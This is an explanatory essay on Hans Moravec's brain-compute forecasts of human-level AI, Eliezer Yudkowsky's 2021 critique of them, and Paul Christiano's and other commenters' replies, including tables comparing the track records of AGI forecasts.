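# Christiano's defense of Moravec-style brain-compute forecasts against Yudkowsky

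## How Moravec dated human-level machines from the brain's computing power

In December 2021 an argument began over whether the computing power of the human brain can be used to forecast when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the method a trick that never works. His first example was a 1988 forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec and that such forecasts had done fairly well compared with the alternatives. Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much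 as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the report as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

Moravec and Cotra both start from a biological anchor, a quantity from biology used to estimate how much computation advanced AI needs. Moravec's anchor was the processing speed of one brain. A brain-compute forecast dates human-level AI by when computers reach that speed. The unit is operations per second (ops/s), where an operation is a step about as simple as adding two numbers. Moravec often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 1,000 MIPS is 10^9 ops/s. He wrote of "humanlike" machines and "human equivalence"; the usual term now is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

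### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec came to the problem through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, and was trying to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of camera images. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that. His first estimate of the computing power needed for the whole job compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits, and came to about 10^12 ops/s. The nearest surviving text is *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), where he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and concluded that the brain was about a million times more powerful than a PDP-10, the standard AI machine of the day.

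Counting switches is a poor guide to useful work, and by the mid-1980s Moravec had a better idea. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does something he knew how to program. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each reporting whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina refreshes these reports about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So matching the retina takes

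1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 ops/s.

The remaining step is to estimate how many retinas' worth of tissue a brain contains. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) arrived at 10^13 ops/s for the brain, which implies a factor of 10,000. He later said that he had scaled by neuron count, but the counts in his 1998 paper (100 million neurons in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give a factor of only 1,000, so the 1988 figure seems to rest on something besides neuron count alone. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 ops/s. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he used weight. Dividing 1,500 grams of brain by 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry gives a factor of 75,000, and he rounded the result to the same 10^14 ops/s.

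The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper ran a set of objections beside it, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, opening with those of the economist Hanson (1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimized and unusually regular, and that the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, might do far more per unit of tissue. His own rough count of signals between cortical columns came to 10^16 ops/s. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had one with a convincing computational counterpart. But he defended scaling by volume rather than neuron count, arguing that tissue is what uses an organism's resources and that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He also thought that relying on the retina could bias the estimate in either direction.

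Moravec's one independent check on his brain figure was chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS of chess computation, or a thirtieth of the brain figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction separately. A brain figure ten times larger would have implied a fraction of one three-hundredth, which sounds about as plausible.

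Moravec's figure of 10^14 ops/s has two limits that matter for later arguments. First, it assumes efficient programs that imitate what large groups of neurons accomplish. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. Second, it covers only the speed needed to run the machine, not training compute, the total number of operations used to produce an AI model. Moravec did see that training and running could need different amounts of computing power. In 1998 he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into every robot sold.

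### From a speed to a date

To get a date, Moravec plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought over the century and extended the curve. The trend is Moore's Law in its loose sense, the long exponential fall in the price of computation. If a fixed sum buys C ops/s today, and the computing it buys doubles every T years, the same sum will buy the brain's estimated B ops/s after T × log2(B/C) years.

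By Moravec's figures, a personal computer in 1999 was a million times too slow to match the human brain, or 20 doublings short. Computing power at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, closing the gap would take 20, 30 or 40 years respectively. Moravec wrote that it would take "30 or 40 years" at the present pace, although the 1990s rate he gave implies 20. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated two or three decades.

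The hardware date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so it is not very sensitive to errors in that estimate. An error of a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which moves the date by about three to seven years. Moravec could therefore raise his requirement tenfold in the 1990s and still expect cheap machines to meet it by about 2030, since he had also concluded that prices were falling faster than before.

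### The dates he gave

Moravec gave separate dates for large machines as fast as the brain, cheap computers as fast as the brain, and machines that would do what people do. Readers have often treated these as a single forecast, so the table lists them separately. Besides the texts above, it draws on Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) and a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University excerpts in its database of predictions.

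| Year of statement | Brain figure | Large machine | Cheap computer | Machine of human ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 (as recalled in 2004) | 10^12 ops/s | about 1984, for a few billion dollars | no date | no separate date |
| 1976 | a million PDP-10s | about 1986, for $1 million | no date | "within reach" at the same time |
| 1988 | 10^13 ops/s | before 2010, for $10 million | by 2030, for $1,000 | human equivalence in 40 years, about 2028 |
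| 1991 | 10^13 ops/s | no date | hardware within 50 years, no price | 2030 to 2040 |
| 1995 | not given | no date | no date | robots that plan by 2030, better than people at every job by about 2040 |
| 1998 | 10^14 ops/s | about 2008, for tens of millions of dollars | 2020s | within about 50 years |
| 1999 | 10^14 ops/s | no date | about 2029 to 2039 | 2040, surpassing people well before 2050 |
| 2004 | 10^14 ops/s | 10^13 already reached | about 2030, for $1,000 | no date |

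Yudkowsky's critics dispute, among other things, whether the 1988 entry in the last column is a forecast of intelligent machines or only of hardware. On either reading, the dates for human-level ability tend to move later. In the 1970s Moravec expected it within about ten years, and Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, still expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In both 1988 and 1999 the date was forty years away. The cheap-computer date hardly changed over the same period. By the late 1990s, then, Moravec expected human-level ability up to a decade or so after the hardware, whereas in 1988 the two dates had nearly coincided.

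Moravec's recollections in 2004 don't quite match what he had written. He remembered the early plan as an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, costing billions. His 1976 essay described a million small computers at $1,000 each, for a total of $1 billion, which he expected to fall to $1 million within ten years. He also remembered predicting in the 1980s that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 teraops by 2020 or 2030, but in his 1988 book he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do so by 2030. The prices differ tenfold, so anyone scoring the forecast should use the book.

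### Why one supercomputer would not be enough

Moravec estimated that by 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but he did not expect this to produce AI. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and that such machines were needed for physics calculations that nothing else could do. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

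Moravec's second reason was about research. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the computers AI researchers used stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and a growing number of groups shared them. Moravec called this the big freeze and blamed it for the field's slow progress. Hanson asked why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, the field shouldn't fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

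Moravec answered with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers each have a $100,000 workstation that runs at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, so their machines reach 10^8 MIPS in year 20. With only ten researchers, each given a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many useful discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model left out how discoveries depend on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines, which was the point in dispute. His objection seems right. Moravec's intuition was that computing power set the pace of progress "under current circumstances", and he granted that a sudden glut of it would expose other bottlenecks.

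McCarthy, Moravec's old adviser, disagreed at a more basic level. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would get there even with a billion times the power. In his view, AI lacked theory, and he hoped for what people now call algorithmic progress, better methods that reach the same result with less computation.

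McCarthy also called it simply false that, as Moravec had written, "known brute force solutions" existed for most AI problems and the only obstacle was slow machines. He proposed a test. By Moravec's own numbers, the laboratory's computer should need 160,000 seconds, or under two days, to fully analyze a million-pixel picture. If a brute-force method for vision existed, McCarthy argued, Moravec could run it on one picture and show the result. Moravec still kept the sentence about brute-force solutions in his 1978 version.

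McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power. He also did not dispute the price curve. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, his review of the manuscript for Harvard University Press, McCarthy (1986) found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

### How the hardware forecast turned out

Moravec's forecast for large machines came true years early. He had predicted that $10 million would buy 10 teraops (trillion operations per second) before 2010. Moravec reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 teraops. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that Moravec "just about nailed this part", and gives 2008 as the actual year. That date looks too late, since Moravec counted several supercomputers above that speed in the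 early 2000s.

Computing per dollar in personal computers grew more slowly after 1999 than in the 1990s, when it doubled every year. Moravec's example in 1999 was a $1,600 Apple laptop with a little over 500 MIPS. *Rise of the Robots*, Scientific American's 2008 update of his article, cites a $1,099 Apple laptop with about 10,000 MIPS. That is roughly 29 times as much computing per dollar in nine years, or a doubling every 22 months. At that pace, a $1,000 machine would reach 10^13 ops/s only in the late 2020s, and 10^14 in the 2030s.

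Graphics processors made up the difference. Nvidia's RTX 5080, released in 2025 at a list price of $999, has a peak of about 5.6 × 10^13 ops/s in single-precision arithmetic and passes 10^14 in the lower-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The RTX 5060, at $299, peaks at about 1.9 × 10^13, so by 2026 a complete computer for around $1,000 could meet the 1988 target of 10^13 ops/s some four years early. Peak figures overstate a chip's performance in practice, but the RTX 5080 would exceed the target at a fifth of its peak. Moravec had not expected the forecast to depend on specialized chips. In 1998 he told a commentator who championed them that their advantage "may be fleeting". He had once got only about 40 MIPS of useful work out of a 4,096-processor machine, when his desktop computer did 20.

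Memory has lagged far behind processing speed. Moravec's rule of thumb was one megabyte for every MIPS, which comes to 100 terabytes for a brain of 10^14 ops/s. The $999 card has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of that.

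## Yudkowsky's argument that forecasts from biology never work

Yudkowsky argues that predicting when computers will be fast enough for AI does not tell us when AI will arrive. He does not dispute Moravec's hardware curve. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents the argument through scenes set in different years, in which a character called Eliezer argues with people who think they have worked out when AI will arrive. The Moravec in the 1988 scene is partly invented, and the post sometimes calls him "Imaginary Moravec". He uses the real Moravec's retina calculation and figure of 10^13 ops/s, but he predicts strong AI around 2010, whereas the real Moravec predicted that a $10 million computer would reach that speed around then.

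The invented Moravec also claims more precision than the real one. He says two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. In a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Lukas Finnveden asked where Moravec had written this, and quoted a passage from *Mind Children* in which a thousandfold error shifts the arrival of fully intelligent machines by 20 years.

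### The three factors

In Yudkowsky's account the date depends on three things. Write H(t) for the computing power available at time t, K(t) for what people know at that time about building minds, and R(K) for the computing power that builders with knowledge K would need. AGI becomes possible at the first time t when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

The computing power available rises over time. The computing power needed to build AGI falls as understanding grows, because people who understand more can do the same job with less. The two lines should therefore cross at some point, and Yudkowsky counts "AGI eventually" among the few predictable facts about the future. Finding the date requires both lines, but Moravec graphed only the available computing power. For the computing power needed, he used the brain's 10^13 ops/s, a constant that doesn't depend on how much people understand.

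Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the catastrophe, because nobody knows the current minimum. He thinks most forecasts of new technology have the same problem. People foresaw flight and nuclear weapons, but two years beforehand some still thought they were fifty years away. He thinks the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know".

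The real Moravec believed that computing power sets the pace of AI research, in which case K follows H. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He thought forecasters should focus mostly on hardware, because computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the labor spent on AI by only a few.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that constant labor still produces new algorithms, and asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that more computing power helps each algorithm only within a certain range, above which returns diminish steeply, and that new algorithms extend the range. If Xu is right, K can keep pace with H for decades. But R is then effectively infinite for people who have only the old algorithms, and the steady pace doesn't show how much more progress is needed.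 Moravec still needed a reason to think that the required computing power was near 10^13.

### Why a mind could need less computation than a brain

Yudkowsky's only confident claim about R is that enough knowledge would bring it below the brain's own figure. Even a fast neuron manages only about 200 spikes a second, so whatever the brain does at the speed of perception must be done in about a hundred successive steps. The brain makes up for this with massive parallelism. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking the operations in turn, but the reverse doesn't hold in general, since some steps need the results of earlier ones. A brain may therefore use a vast number of operations on a job that a chip could do with few. Similarly, exact circuits can easily imitate noisy ones, but a brain would need more synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly than a chip would need transistors.

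Yudkowsky's other argument is that biology is inefficient. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, and adds that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. The commenter jacob_cannell disputed the physics. He argued that cells copy DNA using no more than about ten times the theoretical minimum energy per bit, and that the usual minimum applies only to computation that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time.

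This dispute matters less than it seems, because R counts operations and the half-million figure is about energy. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of a calculator, which uses less energy than a person to multiply two four-digit numbers, even if each transistor operation uses more energy than a nerve impulse, because it needs far fewer operations. The serial argument does bear on R, but joshc pointed out that AI systems also rely on massive parallelism to get their answers and training updates quickly, so in practice they give up some of the advantage Yudkowsky describes.

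None of this implies that the first AGI will run on less computing power than a brain has. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which by Moravec's figures was over a million times slower than a brain. The textbook is his standard for what full knowledge would allow, and the first builders won't have it. A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks why, if the brain figure is too high, Yudkowsky wouldn't have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight, but his two claims are consistent under the three factors, because R can be below 10^13 for someone who knows everything and far above it for the people of 2010.

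### The 20-watt analogy and the evolution estimate

Yudkowsky argues that Moravec's reasoning "proves too much", because if matching the brain's use of one resource gives a date for AGI, matching its use of another should too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI should need about 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. People reject the energy version because they know how differently brains and chips use electricity. They know far less about how brains and future AIs use computation, and Yudkowsky expects that if they knew more, they would find differences just as large.

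The analogy is unfair to Moravec in one way, because computing power did seem to matter to progress in robotics, whereas a lack of electric power was not holding robots back in 1988. Moravec recalled that robots began to succeed at tasks like driving long distances in the 1990s, as the computers available to them went from 1 MIPS to 100 MIPS. This supports forecasting from computation rather than watts, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to need the same amount of computation as a brain.

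Later forecasters changed Moravec's estimate or estimated a different quantity. In the 2004 scene, the inventor Ray Kurzweil puts the brain at 2 × 10^16 ops/s, 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, and expects a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023 and to be ten billion times faster than a brain by 2049. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil at a talk why the curve should continue at the same rate for decades after human-level AI, when machines thinking thousands of times faster than people could be designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that the machines' faster research was what would keep the curve going at that rate. Yudkowsky's point seems right, but it affects H only after AGI exists, so it doesn't undermine Moravec's use of the curve.

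In the 2006 scene, someone on the internet adds up all the computation done by every brain before modern humans, gets about 10^43 operations (Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact exponent), and concludes that AGI is a long way off. This figure, a total rather than a speed, is meant to fix an omission in Moravec's method by counting the computation needed to create a brain as well as to run one. Yudkowsky thinks it repeats Moravec's error, because human researchers and the programs they train don't search the way evolution does, so the amount of computation evolution used is no guide to how much they will need.

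Yudkowsky adds that people could have foreseen that the estimate would be too high. Re-running evolution was appealing because it required no idea of how to design a mind, but people were bound to learn something about that. He says he dismissed the number as absurdly large without foreseeing gradient descent, the method of many small corrections that now trains neural networks. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post that takes Yudkowsky's side, raises a further problem with Cotra's later version of the estimate. Over 90 percent of the computation it counts comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose individual computations had no bearing on how humans evolved.

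The evolution figure might still serve as an upper bound. The commenter TekhneMakre extrapolated a thousandfold gain in computing per dollar each decade and got AGI "before 2150-ish". Veedrac replied that Moore's Law would almost surely not last another 130 years, so the upper bound doesn't give a usable date.

### Why he refuses to treat the brain figure as a base rate

A forecaster might accept all of this and still want to start from Moravec's number for lack of a better one. Yudkowsky gives that position to a character named Humbali, who calls the brain figure a base rate, the ordinary frequency a careful forecaster starts from. Humbali says that AGI would be unlikely if the best supercomputers ran at only 10^7 ops/s, and that its absence would be surprising if they ran at 10^19. Humbali concludes that anyone unsure of their own model should spread their guesses around 2010.

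Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from cases similar enough to the one at hand, and that evolution producing a human is too unlike engineers producing an AGI. He also objects to putting the median at the brain figure, since nobody has shown that the first AGI is as likely to need less computing power than a brain as it is to need more. Humbali's range is so wide that a correct forecast would mean little, since it spans 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 years of progress if computing power doubles every year and 60 if it doubles every 18 months.

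### How far an error moves the date

The same conversion shows how much the whole argument depends on the size of the possible error in R. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if R is wrong by n orders of magnitude and computing power doubles every T years, the date moves by about

3.3 × n × T years.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom gives 18 months as the standard doubling time and 12 months as the most recent one. He notes that doubling every 12 months means a thousandfold gain in ten years. The table uses both doubling times.

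| Error in R | Shift if T = 1 year | Shift if T = 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 10 years | 15 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 30 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 33 years | 50 years |

Yudkowsky's invented Moravec uses the first row. He grants that he could be wrong by three orders of magnitude, equates that to ten years of Moore's Law, and gives a range of 2000 to 2020. This implies a doubling time of one year, which the real Moravec reported for the 1990s. The passage Finnveden quoted from Moravec's 1988 book gives 20 years for the same error, which implies a doubling time of two years.

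Three orders of magnitude is a fair allowance for disagreement about the brain itself. Moravec's 1988 figure and Kurzweil's are a little further apart than that. An investigation for Open Philanthropy, which consulted more than 30 experts, concluded that 10^15 ops/s, a figure between those two, is more likely than not enough. A brain-compute forecast would be a rough but useful guide if this were the only uncertainty, but Yudkowsky claims that the uncertainty about how much compute a machine needs relative to a brain is far larger. His 1995 home computer is over six orders of magnitude below Moravec's later brain figure, and because so little is known, the requirement could also be far above it. With ten orders of magnitude of possible error on each side, the forecast would span most of a century or more.

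The table also assumes that R is constant. If better methods halved R as often as hardware doubled, the two lines would approach each other twice as fast, and every shift in the table would be half as long. But Yudkowsky would not accept a steady rate of halving, because he expects knowledge to advance partly through changes of method whose timing nobody can predict.

### Whether the missing factor can be estimated

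The invented Moravec gives the best reply in the dialogue when he says that his calculation is surely not "zero evidence". He argues that evolution, which has no foresight, produced general intelligence with about 10^13 ops/s, so engineers with the same computing power should be able to do it too, perhaps with one or two orders of magnitude of overhead. Yudkowsky replies that, by this theory, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. This is a good test, but according to the real Moravec, nobody had run it, because AI researchers were not using supercomputers.

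ESRogs, a commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, disputed the claim that R is unknowable. R can be written as the brain's computation B multiplied by a ratio r, the number of operations a machine needs for each one the brain uses. ESRogs saw nothing mysterious about r, because one could look at how much computation past and present systems needed to match people at various tasks, and how r varies between tasks and over time. Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt by Open Philanthropy to estimate r by comparing designed systems with evolved ones.

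ESRogs conceded that B is worth knowing only if r is not too uncertain. For example, if B is uncertain by 1.5 orders of magnitude and r by 2, and their errors are independent, the squares of the uncertainties add and the total is 2.5 orders of magnitude. Knowing B exactly would cut that total by a fifth. If r is uncertain by 10 orders of magnitude instead, the total is 10.1, and knowing B exactly would cut it by about one percent.

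Moravec's retina calculation was already the kind of measurement ESRogs wanted, because it counted the instructions in a working vision program. He had no such measurement for reasoning or planning, at which no program came close to a person. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the general point with Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by a factor of about 4.6, because the errors partly cancel, but a single guess with no connection to reality makes the answer useless even if the other four are good.

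ESRogs is right that r can be studied, and the case for studying it gets stronger as machines match people at more kinds of work. In 1988 there was very little evidence to study. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good objection to a confident date from that period, but weaker support for the claim that the estimate of the brain's compute carries no information at all.

### Unsound method and bad record

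The phrase "trick that never works" in the title of Yudkowsky's post makes two claims. One is that the method is unsound, which everything above bears on. The other is about track record, that the method has failed whenever people tried it. Neither claim implies the other, because sound and unsound methods can both produce right or wrong forecasts. Christiano treated them separately in his comment, allowing that Yudkowsky's points about method might be sound even if the claim about track record had no support.

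The post contains few forecasts that could be shown to have failed when it appeared in December 2021. Kurzweil's date for a brain-equivalent $1,000 computer was still two years away. The evolution estimate included no date, only the conclusion that AGI was not coming soon, which was still correct fifteen years later. The remaining forecasts are one that Yudkowsky made as a teenager in 1999 and a prediction of strong AI in 2010 that the real Moravec may never have made.

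## Christiano's reply and the record of Moravec's forecast

Christiano's comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* are short, and he began by admitting that he had only skimmed the post. He disputed Yudkowsky's reading of Moravec and argued that nobody can call a forecasting method a failure without comparing it with another. By that standard, he said, forecasts resembling biological anchors had done "relatively well". He later added that Moravec's view looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's views from ten years later. He didn't list the forecasts he had in mind, and he said that evidence about what other methods had predicted could easily change his mind.

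### The 2010 date

As far as Christiano could tell, the 2010 date came from the one sentence in *Mind Children* that gives Moravec's hardware dates (before 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer). From the surrounding text, he inferred that Moravec expected transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. In another comment, he described Moravec's expectation as 2030 rather than 2010. He added that Yudkowsky also often described the views of living people, and that these descriptions turned out to be poor when Christiano asked the people themselves.

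Two other commenters consulted Moravec's texts. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, pointed out that Moravec's 1998 paper predicted brain-equivalent computers for $1,000 in the 2020s, and that only the steepest of its trend lines gave 2020 or 2021. Moravec also didn't commit to an estimate of how long it would take to turn such computers into intelligent machines. Gwern read him as saying that serious research can begin once the hardware is cheap.

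Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first passed on another reader's claim that the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's 1988 book refers to intelligent machines and not only to hardware. After skimming the book himself, he concluded that the 40 years referred to when a personal computer would match the brain's computing power, and that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. He quoted a passage describing a robot of about 2038 that reasons far better than a person but sees and moves only about as well as one.

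So the 1988 forecast of human-level machines could mean 2028 or 2038, depending on which passage one uses, but neither passage supports 2010. Still, *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that copies part of the Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute, presents human-level AI by 2010 as Moravec's own prediction and says it failed.

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec, in 1998, might have been making an "updated version of his wrong argument", after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. Moravec revised both his brain figure and his date in the 1990s. But the 40-year heading was already in the 1988 book, so he can't have added it later to defend his prediction for 2010.

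Yudkowsky could make a better argument, that Moravec should have predicted 2010 whether or not he did. If AI lacked only the brain's computing power, somebody should have been able to build it with a $10 million machine that had that much power. Moravec's answer was that progress depends on the computers most researchers can afford. A participant in a later discussion on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published his post, reasoned that AGI should then have followed before long if someone had spread a trillion dollars of computing among 10,000 researchers in 2010. Each researcher would have had $100 million, enough for ten of Moravec's brain-equivalent machines. The participant thought this less plausible than Moravec's other predictions, but still possible.

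The same discussion contains a stronger reason not to expect AGI in 2010. A neural network has to run a huge number of times while it learns. A machine that only matches the speed of one brain would need twenty years to give a network twenty years of experience, so training the network faster requires a much larger machine than running it. This is a good defense of the later date, but it probably wasn't Moravec's reason in 1988, since he expected people to write most of a robot's mind as software.

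### Whether "never works" needs a rival method

Christiano's point about comparison implies, for example, that a method with a poor record, whose forecasts miss by twenty years, is still the one to use if the forecasts of every other method miss by fifty. He thought the title of the post was "mostly misleading clickbait" if Yudkowsky offered only points about method and no evidence about past forecasts.

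Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that a criticism can be useful without offering a complete alternative. He had talked to several superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, and found that they did complicated things they couldn't easily explain. He had still learned something from conversations in which someone told him only that a method didn't work. Such critics could usually offer at most a list of other factors to watch, and he thought Yudkowsky's post had clearly offered that much.

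Christiano agreed that people may say something else is better without being able to say precisely what it is. But he objected that "never works" is a claim about the past, and that it is hard to give evidence about how well a method has worked without saying what it is being compared to. Habryka's objection defends Yudkowsky's argument about the three factors, which can be correct without a rival forecast, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about past performance.

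Shulman came closest to supplying some of it. He wrote that Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem", although AI was "definitely years behind" the forecasts. Moravec and Kurzweil, like the computing industry, had not foreseen the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. They also expected prices to fall faster than they did. But by 2021 an AI boom that used enormous amounts of computing power was under way, and Shulman thought those amounts were in about the right range.

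The range is better evidence for Moravec than any single date. If the computing power needed for AI could be ten orders of magnitude above or below the brain's, it would be a considerable coincidence if machines started doing many human tasks at close to the brain's computing power. This evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers use the computers they have, so anything they build will appear at the computing power of its day. The commenter adamShimi made a related reply to Shulman, saying that Yudkowsky was attacking the soundness of Moravec's reasoning, and that Moravec's accuracy wasn't impressive enough to suggest that his method was strong despite looking bad.

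### Moravec against other forecasters

Moravec's forecast can be compared with forecasts made in other ways. Two of the best known come from founders of AI research, who judged from the progress of their own field. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Yudkowsky's forecast in 1999, when he was a teenager, was for about 2020.

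Several later forecasters relied on the growth of computing. In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued largely from the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that his average date for human-level AGI was 2028. He has since traced his expectation to Kurzweil's argument that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, so his date depends at least partly on growth in compute.

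Others asked researchers. In a large 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2061 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Hanson had a different question. He asked people in various subfields how far their subfield had come toward human level in the past twenty years, and extrapolated. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, answered 5 percent. At a constant pace the whole distance would then take

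20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years.

Hanson's own estimate came to roughly 300 years.

| Forecast | Method | Date for human-level AI or beyond | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | judgment of the field | 1985 | missed by over 40 years |
| Minsky, 1967 | judgment of the field | within a generation, so by the 1990s | missed by about 30 years or more |
| Moravec, 1976 | brain-compute | about 1986 | missed by 40 years or more |
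| Moravec, 1988 | brain-compute | about 2028 (2038 on the later reading) | open |
| Vinge, 1993 | hardware trend | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | personal judgment | about 2020 | missed by 6 years or more |
| Moravec, 1999 | brain-compute | 2040 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | brain-compute | 2029 | open |
| Legg, 2011 | growth of computing and data | 2028 on average | open |
| Hanson, 2010s | past progress by subfield | about 300 years away | open |
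| Researcher survey, 2016 | poll | 2061 | open |

Most of these forecasts are still unresolved, but some can already be compared. Moravec's 2028 will be closer than the survey's 2061 if AGI arrives before 2044, the midpoint of the two dates. He made his forecast 28 years before the survey, with much less to go on. His date will also be closer than Yudkowsky's 2020 whenever AGI arrives, because the midpoint of those two dates, 2024, has already passed. This supports what Christiano said about Moravec's and Yudkowsky's views.

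The result changes if both forecasts come from 1999. By then Moravec was predicting 2040, and the midpoint between that and Yudkowsky's date is 2030. If AGI arrives before 2030, Yudkowsky's date, which he now disowns, will have been closer than Moravec's. By the time of the dispute, Yudkowsky had moved close to Moravec's old date. Astral Codex Ten notes that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

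The 1976 forecast is a problem for Christiano's side. Moravec was already comparing computers with brains, and he missed by decades, just as Simon and Minsky did. Judging the method by his 1988 book alone leaves out this earlier failure. The failure is partly excused because the 1976 forecast also got the hardware badly wrong. Moravec expected the price of a million small computers to fall a thousandfold in ten years. The doubling times he later reported, two years before 1980 and 18 months after it, imply six doublings, or about a 64-fold fall. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if brain-equivalent machines had been cheap in 1986. But it does show that a brain-compute forecast can fail on hardware prices, which are the easier part to predict.

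Yudkowsky also mentions Platt's law, a rule of thumb that people always put strong AI about thirty years away. Kokotajlo pointed other commenters to past predictions collected by AI Impacts, a research group. Matthew Barnett thought they fit the law fairly well, given that it was half in jest. Charlie Steiner noted that the data were sparse before 1994 and that the median prediction since then was about 35 years away.

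The rule is a useful baseline for judging Moravec's forecasts because it requires no knowledge of brains or computers. Applied in 1988, "35 years" gives 2023, five years before Moravec's date, so his forecast improves on the rule only slightly. Applied in 1999, it gives 2034, which will be closer than Moravec's 2040 if AGI arrives before 2037.

Platt's law gives a later date each year. It would have given 2000 in 1965, and it gives 2061 now. A forecast tied to a fixed quantity of computing should not change over time, and Moravec's date for cheap brain-equivalent hardware didn't. But his date for human-level machines slipped by twelve years between 1988 and 1999, which is about what Platt's law would predict.

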